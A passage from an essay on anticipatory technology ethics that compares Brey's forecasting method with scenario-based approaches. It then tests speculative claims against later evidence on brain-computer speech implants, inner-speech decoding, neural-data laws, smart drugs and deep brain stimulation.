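2. They look for existing forecasts of artefacts and applications, and consult engineers, forecasters, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. If this is not enough, they carry out a futures study of their own. They may take ideas from science fiction if they then check whether the ideas are feasible.
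3. They compare the results with a checklist of values in four groups: harms, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. To do this, they turn each value into a condition they can check. If privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself, they ask whether a future system would let people exercise that control.
4. They judge how serious each problem is, how likely it is to become significant, and how it conflicts with other values.
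5. If they wish, they make recommendations to designers or governments, or say who should be responsible for what.

Brey admits that any checklist will be incomplete (few would include rights for robots, for example), so he advises ethicists to also read the literature and consult the people affected.

The levels are useful because they show how much a claim assumes. A worry about reactor waste assumes only that somebody will build reactors. A worry that employers will misuse a medical device assumes that engineers will make the device and that employers will be able to get it and have a reason to misuse it. Even claims at the technology level need care. Brey defines nuclear technology to include fusion as well as fission, and fusion would leave much less long-lived waste.

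The "if" is most likely to be lost in the second step. Brey's ideal result is a "systematic timed prediction" of possible artefacts and applications. He says that many of them may never appear, but a policymaker given a list with dates may forget this. Brey noticed a similar danger in ETICA, an earlier method for assessing information technology. Its researchers gathered expected technologies and ethical issues from government documents, journals and companies' visions, and assumed that these sources together were the best available guide to the future. Brey doubted this because few of the texts used the methods of futures research. If ten papers repeat one company's promise, a researcher could mistake them for ten separate pieces of evidence. Brey's own panels could make the same mistake if all the experts had relied on one promise.

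Palm and Hansson proposed a more modest approach in 2006. In their ethical technology assessment, ethicists stay in close contact with developers and keep assessing their work, without trying to predict far ahead. Brey found this approach vague and its checklist of nine issues too short, since it left out autonomy and informed consent. But repeating the assessment does more than a longer checklist would to keep guesses from being treated as facts, because ethicists can discard a bad guess before they have built much on it.

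### Likely according to whom?

Researchers on TechEthos, a European Union project that ran from 2021 to 2023, tried Brey's method on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) report four gaps in the method. Foresight was not central enough, and users had no clear guidance on how far ahead to look. Brey had also relied mainly on experts and focused on harms at the expense of benefits. An assessor who records only harms cannot tell whether the people harmed also benefit.

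Umbrello and colleagues redrew the levels, starting with families of technologies that share a goal. For example, an assessor might start with climate engineering, then move to carbon capture and storage, then to a technique for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and finally to its use at a particular industrial site. They also wanted the public to take part, and they studied the stories people tell about technology, such as ones where pride leads to catastrophe.

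Umbrello and colleagues' most important change was to ask about "plausible" futures instead of "likely" ones. Experts who call a future likely may have a stake in it, so the researchers ask who considers it likely and on what evidence. They prefer to write several contrasting scenarios and ask which effects different groups would find desirable.

The question about evidence is reasonable, but dropping likelihood is a doubtful answer. Umbrello and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its technical, social, economic and other details fit together. Nordmann's world of mind-reading machines could easily pass this test, however unlikely it is. Without any estimate of likelihood, a government cannot tell which of five coherent scenarios to prepare for first. It would be better for ethicists to give a rough range of likelihood, say who supplied it, and explain why they might be wrong.

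### Stories in which morality changes

Writers of techno-moral scenarios work mainly in the exploratory mode. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2011) complain that most tools for anticipation concentrate on "hard" impacts, such as those on health and safety. Technology also has "soft" impacts on people's roles, responsibilities, identities and moral norms. Some existing methods could deal with these, but their users did not recognise that morality itself changes and that these changes affect technology in turn.

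Brey describes three steps for constructing one of these scenarios. The writer begins with the technology and the moral beliefs, practices and rules that surround it now, then works out what people might argue about. Finally, the writer judges which resolution of the argument is most plausible and describes how it changes the rules and beliefs.

For the second step, writers use a catalogue of arguments that Swierstra and Arie Rip published in 2007. The two had noticed that people make similar arguments about one new technology after another, and that particular arguments provoke particular replies. Promoters promise a benefit, and critics answer that the technology will not work well enough. Critics also object that it will violate rights, cause harm, distribute benefits unfairly or make life worse. Other arguments concern the relation between technology and morality, such as the claim that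 people will get used to an invention as they got used to earlier ones. A writer can use the catalogue to construct a realistic debate about a new technology without inventing every argument.

Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding tried their approach in a scenario about how biomedical nanotechnology might change the rules for medical experiments with human beings in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. These rules depend partly on a distinction between treating patients and doing research on them. That distinction would be harder to draw if a sensor inside a patient's body guided the treatment and also sent data to researchers. People might then change their minds about when doctors need consent, or about what patients owe to medical research.

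The writer can lose the "if" in the third step by choosing one resolution and building the rest of the story on it. Each further choice makes the whole story less likely. Writers can reduce this danger by telling at least two stories that diverge at an important controversy.

Boenink has said that such scenarios are not predictions, but some related work was more ambitious. *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* describes three linked projects whose researchers hoped to "plausibly predict future moral controversies" in cases where it was fairly clear what would be technically feasible. Each project would pair a historical case with controlled speculation about a related technology. The history constrains the speculation somewhat, because the researchers can see how an earlier argument ended. But it is a weak test of their ability to predict, since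 anyone who already knows the ending can find a pattern that leads to it.

Brey objects, on different grounds, that scenario writers describe what people will probably argue about, which may not be what matters most. A harm can go unnoticed because the technology is too complicated for most people to understand, and people may protest because they have misunderstood it. But a government would want to know about both the likely disputes and the most important issues, since even a mistaken protest can stop a useful project.

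### Three claims in one promise

Lucivero and colleagues agreed with Nordmann and Rip that ethicists should check promises before discussing them. But they thought a "reality check" would be harder than it sounded, because a promise about technology usually contains three kinds of claim: that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that it will meet a need.

One of their examples is a fertility chip that the University of Twente announced in 2010. More than 10,000 Dutch couples a year were seeking help to conceive. Doctors usually began by sending the man's sperm to a laboratory, and often had to repeat the test two to five times. The researchers wanted men to be able to test their sperm at home. Sperm cells would flow through a channel under two electrodes, and the chip would count them by detecting the brief change in electrical resistance as each one passed.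 The researchers expected the test to be less awkward for men, more reliable, and cheaper for insurers.

To check whether the chip will work, an ethicist should first ask who is promising it, to whom, and what they hope to gain. But motives alone do not show that a promise is false. Lucivero and colleagues therefore advise ethicists to read scientific journals and visit laboratories, where researchers have to convince other experts and unsolved problems are easier to see. An ethicist could find out there whether similar chips had succeeded, whether this one could distinguish sperm from other particles, and how well the number, movement and shape of sperm indicate fertility.

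The claim about use deserves as much attention. According to the announcement, the user would see only that the test had worked, and a gynaecologist would tell him the result. But a company might sell the chip directly to customers, as happened with genetic tests. A man might then see a low count at home with nobody to explain that doctors often repeat the test.

Lucivero and colleagues find that people's claims about whether a technology will work are often too bold, while their claims about whether it will be desirable are often too cautious because they assume that moral views will stay the same. An ethicist therefore has to be more sceptical about whether the chip will work and more imaginative about how its users' moral views might change. If the test became cheap and private, for instance, a woman might come to expect her partner to take it before she agreed to be examined herself.

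Their test of plausibility is less convincing. They say nobody can establish in advance whether a claim about the future is true, so they treat a claim as plausible if a particular audience finds it credible. This helps explain why promises spread, but people can find false claims credible, as some scientists did with polywater in the 1960s. Evidence from journals and laboratories is a much better guide, and ethicists should report it separately from what an audience believes.

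In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Seth Lazar limits speculation to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and the society that will use it. He then asks whether truly transformative AI lies inside this range. The limit is sensible, but somebody has to decide where it falls. Ethicists would also have to redraw it regularly as the technology improves, much as Palm and Hansson wanted them to repeat their assessments.

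### A memory implant assessed twice

Suppose a laboratory is working on an implant that would improve memory in healthy people, and a health ministry asks for advice.

An ethicist who used Brey's method would begin at the technology level. Engineers would explain that any such implant requires surgery and must interact with the brain, so the risks of surgery would be an issue for every version. At the artefact level, experts might forecast an implant that records brain activity and sends it to the manufacturer to improve the software. At the application level, they might forecast that students would use it for exams and that some employers would demand it.

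The ethicist would then go through the checklist. If owners could not stop the manufacturer from reading their recordings, the implant would fail the test for privacy. If employers could require it, the implant would threaten autonomy, and if only rich students could afford it, it would raise a problem of justice. In the evaluation stage, the ethicist might find that privacy conflicted with safety, because a doctor might need the recordings in an emergency. The ministry would receive a list of problems, with a judgement of how serious and how likely each one was, and perhaps a recommendation that the implant store its recordings under the owner's control.

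A techno-moral scenario about a memory implant would begin with how people treat forgetting now. Friends usually forgive a forgotten birthday, and courts know that honest witnesses make mistakes. The story then introduces the implant, whose makers promise that nobody will lose a memory they care about. Critics object that healthy people should not risk brain surgery, and that the implant gives its users an unfair advantage. Supporters reply that the government could pay for it. Critics answer that people who refused it would then have no excuse for forgetting.

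In one version, society accepts the implant. Courts begin to distrust witnesses who don't have one, and forgetting a promise comes to seem almost as bad as breaking it on purpose. In another, early users cannot get over old quarrels, and people begin to value the ability to forget. The ministry would receive both stories, in which the same implant leads to different ideas of what people owe one another.

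Brey's method is better at finding problems that engineers can fix, such as who controls the recordings. A scenario writer might never mention that problem, because nobody in the story complains about it. But an ethicist who relied on the checklist might miss the change in attitudes to forgetting, since the checklist has no entry for it and forgetting is not a problem now. The stories are less useful to an engineer, who cannot easily design an implant to preserve forgiveness.

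Readers of the two reports may also make different mistakes. An official who reads the list may conclude that employers will demand the implant, because experts rated this as likely. Someone who reads the two stories can hardly believe both, but may assume that one or the other will come true. The implant may also never work, or few healthy people may agree to have brain surgery. Before commissioning either report, the ministry should therefore check the laboratory's claims about how well the implant works and who would want it.

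The ministry could act on some of the advice straight away. If the laboratory is already recording volunteers' brain activity, it can give them control over their data now, which will benefit them even if the implant fails. A law on how courts should treat enhanced witnesses can wait until there is evidence that such witnesses will exist.

### Looking ahead from inside the laboratory

People who practise anticipatory governance use foresight, involve the public, and bring social scientists and humanists into the laboratory to work alongside scientists and engineers. They try to combine these methods because each can correct the others. For example, a scenario may persuade an ethicist that a sensor will threaten patients' privacy, but an engineer working alongside them can explain that it has no way to transmit data.

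According to Urueña's history, this approach developed out of technology assessment. In the 1960s and 1970s, the experts who did these assessments tried to give policymakers objective information about a technology's probable effects. From the mid-1980s, researchers in the Netherlands tried to make assessment part of the design process. In the early 2000s, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed including it in the research itself. Supporters of responsible innovation, a closely related approach, add that researchers and institutions must be able to change direction in response to what they learn. They want to intervene "early enough to be constructive but late enough to be meaningful".

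This arrangement can keep guesses from being treated as facts because people keep comparing their expectations with what is happening in the laboratory. They can notice that this year's prototype has failed without knowing what the technology will look like in 2040. A wrong guess also does less harm, since a research team can change a prototype more easily than a government can repeal a law.

How well this arrangement works depends on how free the participants are to question the research. The National Science Foundation funded the Center for Nanotechnology and Society at Arizona State University, where Guston and his colleagues developed much of this work. Urueña quotes a description of this funding as intended to facilitate American policy for funding nanotechnology. Many institutions at the time also feared that the public would reject nanotechnology, which Rip called "nanophobia-phobia".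 Researchers at a centre in this position can still do honest work, but they may find it easier to ask how scientists should develop nanotechnology than whether they should. The genome project's ethicists had the same difficulty.

### Which methods does Nordmann's charge hit?

Urueña concludes that Nordmann's criticism applies mainly to the predictivist mode, which the founders of anticipatory governance and responsible innovation explicitly reject. They are more comfortable with the exploratory mode, where considering several scenarios makes it harder to believe that any one of them is inevitable. Urueña thinks the critical-hermeneutic mode offers the best protection against treating guesses as facts, because its users examine assumptions that others take for granted.

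The conclusion is largely right, but it may understate how much work Nordmann's criticism applies to. Brey's method, published five years after *If and Then*, is openly based on forecasts, so ethicists had not already given up what Nordmann was attacking. Rueda defines anticipatory ethics as ethical analysis combined with foresight, and contrasts it with speculative ethics, which asks "what if" without trying to predict. If we accept these definitions, anticipatory ethics is more practical and respectable, but its users are also more likely to mistake a guess for a fact, because an expert panel has more reason to believe its own forecast than a philosopher has to believe in an imaginary pill.

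Urueña also classifies anticipatory governance mainly by what its founders wrote about it, though he accepts that the result depends on how people run each exercise.

Ethicists should still use forecasts that have good evidence behind them, and state how uncertain they are. Urueña notes that treating a well-supported future as merely abstract can be harmful, as with climate change. A city planning a sea wall needs an estimate of how far the sea will rise, which it can't get by analysing who promotes the idea of rising seas. For a memory implant that nobody has shown to work, ethicists will usually learn more by comparing scenarios and examining the promises made about it.

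### Have these exercises changed anything?

There is little good evidence that these methods have changed a design, a rule or a research programme. Urueña observes that people credit foresight with many kinds of learning, but that its effects are "often poorly monitored and assessed". Brey gives examples of how ethicists could use his method, but doesn't document any products that engineers changed because of it. Umbrello and colleagues say that developers and firms are increasingly adopting ethical foresight. But a company can adopt a method without acting on the results, and the changes that Umbrello and colleagues describe in detail are to the method itself.

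In one of Sand's examples, institutions responded to criticism. Leading researchers in synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, met in Berkeley in 2006. ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, complained that no civil society representatives had attended, that those who tried to register had been turned away for lack of space, and that society had hardly debated the technology. Sand reports that technology assessment bodies such as the Rathenau Instituut, in the Netherlands, took up such concerns and organised activities that the public could join. Criticism like this had an effect, but it was about how scientists were behaving at the time, so it is better evidence for paying attention to the present, as Nordmann recommends, than for writing scenarios.

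Researchers continue to propose new methods. Bhalla (2025) lists nine existing frameworks, including Brey's, the version by Umbrello and colleagues, and the scenario method, and finds that most have gaps. One complaint is that they apply to too narrow a range of technologies. This may be true, but proposing another framework would not show whether any of them works.

Researchers could do more to test whether early ethical work influences a technology while it is still easy to change. They cannot rerun the Human Genome Project without its ethicists, but a funder often supports dozens of similar projects at once. It could choose half of 40 projects at random, give each an ethicist and a scenario workshop, and record all 40 teams' plans before and after. If the teams that received help changed their designs no more often than the others, the funder would have a good reason to spend the money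 differently. If they changed them more often, independent reviewers could judge whether the changes were improvements. The trial would have to run for several years, and it would still miss slow effects on public opinion or law.

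## How has speculation served the ethics of brain technology?

Critics have accused ethicists who write about the brain of speculating more often than they have accused most other ethicists, and many of the devices they argued over now exist. One of Nordmann's targets was a forecast about brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech. Nordmann quotes it from the draft minutes of a workshop on these devices. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could communicate at 2 bits a minute in 2002, and the best systems reached 40 about four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", the minutes continued, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020.

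### Two points and a curve

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Nordmann counts 40 bits as five letters, or 8 bits a letter. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute, at five letters a word, produces 750 letters, which makes 6,000 bits. The workshop had two measurements, and there are two obvious ways to extend them:

- If the speed rises by the same amount every year, it gains 38 ÷ 4 = 9.5 bits a minute annually and reaches 40 + 14 × 9.5 = 173 in 2020. That is about four words a minute.
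- If the speed multiplies by the same factor every year, the factor is the fourth root of 20, or about 2.11. It then takes ln(6,000 ÷ 40) ÷ ln 2.11 ≈ 6.7 years to reach natural speech, which gives a date of about 2013.

Neither method gives 2020, the workshop's date. By the second method, patients in 2020 would have communicated at about 1.4 million bits a minute, some 240 times as fast as anyone talks. The speed would have had to grow by 43 per cent a year to give the workshop's date, but it had just been growing by 111 per cent a year.

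Nordmann complained that the minutes relied on Moore's law in a field where it did not belong, but he accepted that the calculation led to 2020. He missed a simpler objection, that two measurements cannot distinguish linear from exponential growth. Here, linear growth would produce a device that typed very slowly, while exponential growth would produce one faster than anyone can speak.

### What the implants can do

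By 2020, nobody using a brain-computer interface had come close to natural speech. Brown University (2023) reported that a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak while sensors in her brain recorded its activity. This was more than three times the previous record for an implanted interface. English speakers normally converse at about 160 words a minute.

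The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) gives the error rate for that system and describes another from 2023 that also animated a face on a screen. The newest results include a typing implant, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and a long trial at a patient's home, reported in Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues' *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* (2026). The last column of the table converts each speed to bits at Nordmann's 8 bits a letter. It counts wrong words as if they were right, which makes the less accurate systems look better than they are.

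| Year | What the user tried to do | People | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Speak, with a 125,000-word vocabulary | 1 | 62 | 24% | 2,480 |
| 2023 | Speak silently, with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 1 | 78 | 25% | 3,120 |
| 2026 | Type with paralysed fingers | 2 | up to 22 | 1.6% | up to 880 |
| 2026 | Speak set sentences aloud | 1 | 31 | under 1% | 1,220 |
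| 2026 | Speak set sentences silently | 1 | 50 | 3.5% | 1,990 |
| 2026 | Say whatever he liked at home | 1 | 56 | not measured | 2,240 |

The last three rows describe the same man, named in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) as Casey Harrell. He has ALS, and before the operation he managed about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. In nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The accuracy of over 99 per cent was measured while he read sentences from a screen at 31 words a minute, not during ordinary conversation at 56 words a minute. Of the 183,060 sentences he produced in daily life, he rated 53 per cent as right the first time, corrected 13 per cent himself and rated another 26 per cent as mostly right.

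How accurate a system looks also depends on the test. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes an implant that synthesises a voice directly. Listeners picked the right sentence from six options 94 per cent of the time, but when they had to make out the words without options, the median error rate was 44 per cent.

Harrell's implant connects to computers on a cart by wires that pass through his skull, and a carer needs about 20 minutes to set it up each day. Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted device, announced in September that its first participant had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. These results are remarkable, but nearly every one comes from a single patient.

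### Was there a trend?

Besides doubting the date, Nordmann claimed in a footnote that no existing trend, however long it continued, led from controlling a device by concentrating to "a speech-like communication of thought". He argued that thoughts have meaning, and that scientists had tried for centuries to find thoughts in the brain as physical objects, without clear progress. He suggested that thoughts might exist only among people who share a language, not inside individual brains. Until somebody settled such debates, he wrote, the technology would not even be on a trajectory like Moore's law.

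Harrell can talk to his family even though nobody has settled these questions. His electrodes lie in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say a word, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of 39 English speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words to fit. This doesn't require locating a thought or having a theory of what thoughts or meanings are.

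The early devices also offered more of a path to decoding speech than Nordmann allowed. In July 2006, months before he submitted his article, researchers reported in Nature that a paralysed man could move a cursor by intending to move his hand. Decoding intended speech movements was a large step further, but it used the same principle. To judge the forecast, an ethicist could have asked neuroscientists whether the brain still sends readable commands to paralysed muscles, which would have been much more useful than extrapolating from a trend.

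Nordmann was right about the inference, however. Patients reached 56 words a minute because engineers recorded a different activity and added much better software, not because patients got steadily better at spelling. A trend line from 2002 to 2026 would therefore combine several kinds of machine. Nordmann was also right that nobody can yet transmit thoughts in general, but the workshop had predicted only the speed of natural speech, so he answered a bolder claim than the one he quoted.

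Nordmann and Rip gave another reason for doubt in 2009. They argued that because the brain is plastic, its functions have no simple location, and it would adapt to an implant in ways nobody could predict. The worry was sensible, but in Harrell's case the pattern of activity across most of the electrodes stayed fairly similar for more than 18 months, and the software adjusted automatically to the slow changes.

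### Silent words

Decoding attempted speech raises few worries about mind reading, because the user has to try to talk. Decoding inner speech, the silent voice many people hear when they read or when they rehearse a phone number, is much closer to what ethicists feared.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied inner speech in four people who already had implants. They found that a silently imagined word produced a pattern of brain activity much like the one for an attempted word, only weaker. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them. The computer got between 14 and 33 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent wrong with 125,000 words, which two participants tried. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because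 it took less effort.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could partly decode the sequence from a speech area while she was remembering it, but not when she had only one arrow to remember or when she saw the movements as a drawing. This suggests she was repeating the words to herself. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

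These results surprised people who think of mind reading as fantasy, but the computer produced mostly gibberish when researchers asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, and they note that much thinking may not take the form of words. Christian Herff, a researcher who was not involved, told The New York Times (2025) that some people "really seem to think this way", which leaves open how many others do.

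All this also requires brain surgery. Recording through the scalp is much less precise, and *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) describes inner speech as harder to decode this way than imagined movement. It also notes that nobody had previously tested a published deep-learning system for the task on more than one set of recordings. A company that sells headsets is therefore a long way from reading its customers' silent sentences, even though *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats it as settled science that brain recordings can reveal inner speech.

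The worry about privacy did influence the research. Kunz and colleagues cite the concern that an implant might "read into thoughts or internal monologues", and they tested two protections. First, they trained the decoder to respond only to attempted speech by giving it examples of inner speech labelled as silence. This worked well on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it live. Second, they added a silent password, so that the computer decoded nothing until the user imagined a chosen keyword. In one participant, it was 98.75 per cent accurate at detecting whether the keyword had been imagined. Ethical concern thus changed an experiment while the technology was still easy to alter. However, the researchers were responding to people who worked with speech implants or might use them, and they could test both protections because the implants already existed.

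Harrell has a more ordinary protection. His system stores what he says to improve the decoder, but he can switch on a "privacy mode" that stops the recording. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, also raises the question of how to interpret the output of such systems. A language model selects plausible words, so it can produce a fluent sentence the user never intended. For someone who has to consent to an operation or instruct a lawyer through an implant, this risk may matter more than mind reading.

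### Laws on neural data

Legislators acted before anyone had decoded inner speech from a large vocabulary. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, one of the senators behind the amendment, later bought an Emotiv headset that records brain activity through the scalp, and sued the company over its handling of his data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data.

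In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on it in 2025. That November, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor staff productivity.

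Early ethical work clearly contributed to this. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed several new human rights, including mental privacy, and a group led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering made related proposals in Nature. Yuste then worked with the Chilean senators, and the Neurorights Foundation, which he co-founded, campaigned for the laws in Colorado and California. Nita Farahany, a law professor who had long written about freedom of thought, co-chaired the experts who drafted UNESCO's text. Few other articles in anticipatory ethics have led so directly to a statute; the genome project's ethicists waited 13 years for an act based on similar concerns.

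It is less clear that this vindicates the kind of speculation Nordmann attacked. By 2017 companies were already selling headsets that record brain activity. These laws would be useful even if no machine ever read a thought, because a recording of brain activity can reveal epilepsy or show that somebody is falling asleep at work. The prospect of mind reading probably helped campaigners get legislators' attention, but existing products justify most of the rules. Chile's constitutional clause is aimed more at future technology. It is short and general and leaves the details to later laws, which is a reasonable way to prepare for something nobody can describe yet.

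The focus on the brain may also have had a drawback. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information. It covers a headset recording that shows an employee is anxious, but not the same conclusion drawn from how the employee types. Both should concern anyone who worries about employers discovering what their staff feel.

### The smart drug debate

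Ethicists spent even more effort on drugs that would make healthy people think better. Some of the drugs existed, such as the stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention disorders and some students take to study. Ethicists speculated about what these drugs did and how many people took them.

Racine, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, examined how this speculation had contributed to the debate and damaged it. They identified four groups of assumptions. The first concerned terminology, since calling a student's use of a stimulant "cognitive enhancement" already suggests that it works. The other three concerned whether the drugs were safe and effective, how many people used them and whether this would become normal, and whether society needed ethical reflection and rules.

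An ethicist might write that healthy students are enhancing themselves, that more will follow because the drugs work, that those who refuse will fall behind, and that universities therefore need a policy. Together these claims make an if-and-then statement about drugs that any pharmacist could supply. If the drugs do little for healthy people, the second and third claims lose most of their support. Universities might still need a policy, but its purpose would be to deal with students who are taking prescription drugs for little benefit.

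Such an assumption can easily go wrong, for example about the number of users. Sean McCabe and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 students at 119 American colleges in 2001, and 4.1 per cent said that they had taken prescription stimulants non-medically in the past year. The figure ranged from zero to 25 per cent at individual colleges. A writer who reported only that use was "as high as 25 per cent" would be quoting a real result but would lead readers to think that use was about six times as common as it was. Bioethicists made a similar mistake with the donepezil experiment on pilots.

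Racine and colleagues recommended that bioethicists state their assumptions and how much their arguments depend on them, check those assumptions against research in other disciplines, and take a broader view of the subject. They did not conclude that bioethicists should stop speculating. Checking assumptions against other research would probably have helped most here, because pharmacologists and survey researchers already had much of the evidence. Johnson and Romanis later drew on these recommendations for their own safeguards.

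Some of the questions were worth asking regardless of the drugs' effects. An employer who presses staff to take a pill wrongs them whether or not it works, and perhaps more if it doesn't. But the wider debate about enhancement seems to have had little connection to existing products. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (2025) analysed citations in leading bioethics journals and found that none of the most prominent papers in its enhancement topic addressed existing technologies.

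The same analysis gives some reason to doubt that these papers can be defended as philosophy, in which Nordmann himself allowed people to imagine what they liked. Just over 8 per cent of the citations in the enhancement literature went to philosophy journals, compared with 6 per cent in bioethics as a whole, and many of the philosophy articles dealt with disputes within the enhancement debate. If that doubt is right, the writers were neither advising people about real drugs nor doing much to answer older philosophical questions.

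### The neglected issue that became a bubble

Nordmann and Rip told ethicists to stop speculating and suggested a better subject to study, the effect of deep brain stimulation on patients' moods and personalities. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and a device under the skin sends electrical pulses through them. The treatment can relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and doctors also try it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

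*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* agrees with them. Hansson thinks complete mind reading is far off because nobody has a credible way to connect a machine to more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity without destroying the brain. He considers personality change a realistic concern, since it is a known effect of tumour surgery and other brain operations. He adds that unwanted psychological changes seem rare in current uses of deep brain stimulation, but that doctors should watch for them when they stimulate new areas or introduce implants that also monitor the brain.

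Nordmann had been much less careful in *If and Then*. He told ethicists to turn from fantasies to present technology, but he described the treatment in terms that would frighten a patient. He wrote that it works by "performing very small lobotomies" and that it brings to mind remote-controlled humans. A lobotomy permanently cuts connections in the brain. Inserting an electrode does some damage, but doctors can adjust the current or switch it off.

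In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. Theoretical articles that mentioned such changes had become more common, but there were few first-hand studies of patients to support them. Many of the reports described single cases, and ethicists returned repeatedly to a few striking ones, such as a patient who felt like an "electric doll". Gilbert and colleagues concluded that an unproven claim had become a narrative that nobody challenged, which they called a speculative bubble. They still considered the possible changes an important concern and asked for better research.

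Gilbert had helped draw attention to the subject. Hansson quotes a 2014 article in which Gilbert and Eliza Goddard criticised ethicists for discussing mind control while ignoring how implants affected patients' sense of who they were. Four years later, Gilbert found that many ethicists had taken up the subject but few people had studied the patients.

The review shows that evidence was scarce, but this does not mean that the changes are rare. Suppose that 3 per cent of patients undergo a serious change of personality. A study of 20 patients would then have about a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of including none of them. A single case report can establish that a change happened, but not how often to expect one. In 2018 a cautious ethicist could say that some patients reported troubling changes and that nobody knew how common these were.

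Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied along these lines in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. The group included two neurosurgical researchers as well as Maslen and Savulescu, whose perfect pill and God Machine belong to the theoretical side of the field. They accepted that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence, but wanted to scale back the debate rather than end it. They thought philosophers still had a role, partly in clarifying concepts. For example, a psychologist who wants to measure whether a patient has become less authentic has to know what authenticity means.

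Clinicians raised another difficulty, that of identifying what causes a personality change after surgery. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (2019) points out that Parkinson's disease itself can cause depression, anxiety, apathy and delusions, and that other treatments have psychological side effects. If a patient becomes withdrawn a year after surgery, either the electrodes or the disease may be responsible, so researchers need a comparison with similar patients who did not have the operation. Even then, a difference might not come from the current. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021) lists three plausible causes: effects on nearby brain networks, the experience of living with a machine in one's head, and changes in work and relationships after the operation.

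In their reply to critics, Gilbert and colleagues argued that if patients refuse or delay treatment because unsubstantiated claims by ethicists made them fear a change of personality, those ethicists bear great responsibility for the result. The charge is serious but conditional, and supporting it would require evidence that patients refused or delayed treatment because of what ethicists wrote. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), a review of the psychological evidence, reports that candidates often worry about unwanted effects, but those worries could have come from relatives, doctors or films.

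Later interviews suggest that the changes are real for some people. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), a few patients and carers described impulsiveness, irritability, euphoria or selfishness after the operation. One carer's relative began to cry at films, which he had never done before. Some changes disappeared within months and others lasted. Some of them exaggerated traits that had developed during the illness.

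The original question may be the wrong one for psychiatric patients. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and many felt more like themselves than they had during the illness. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) calls the ethical debates about personality in psychiatry largely speculative, and suggests that what counts as a side effect in Parkinson's disease may be part of recovery for psychiatric patients. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) cites a stronger view, held by some clinicians, that the treatment has failed if a depressed patient's personality stays the same.

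So ethicists can drop the "if" even when they write about a treatment that hospitals already offer. Here they assumed that the electrodes caused the changes and that the changes were common, much as other writers assumed that mind-reading machines were coming. Nordmann's advice to study present technology makes this mistake easier to correct, though it does not prevent it. Because hospitals were already treating patients, Gilbert and colleagues could search for studies of them, and the researchers who worked on depression could interview people before and after the operation.

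## What became of the other futures that Nordmann doubted?

Nordmann accused people of dropping the "if" on other subjects besides the brain. In the same paper he discussed molecular manufacturing, the end of ageing, diagnoses without cures, criminal responsibility for machines and human-level artificial intelligence. He also named present technologies that he thought these futures were drawing attention away from. Nearly twenty years later, both lists can be checked against what has happened since.

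### Nanofactories

Nordmann took the prediction of global abundance from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that wanted governments to prepare for nanofactories. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, recalled that the group had first said nanofactories might exist by 2010, were likely by 2015 and would "almost certainly" arrive by 2020. It had since moved the last date to between 2020 and 2025. *Nanotechnology's Future*, in Scientific American, similarly forecast networks of molecular devices after 2015 to 2020, whose uses might include anti-ageing treatments.

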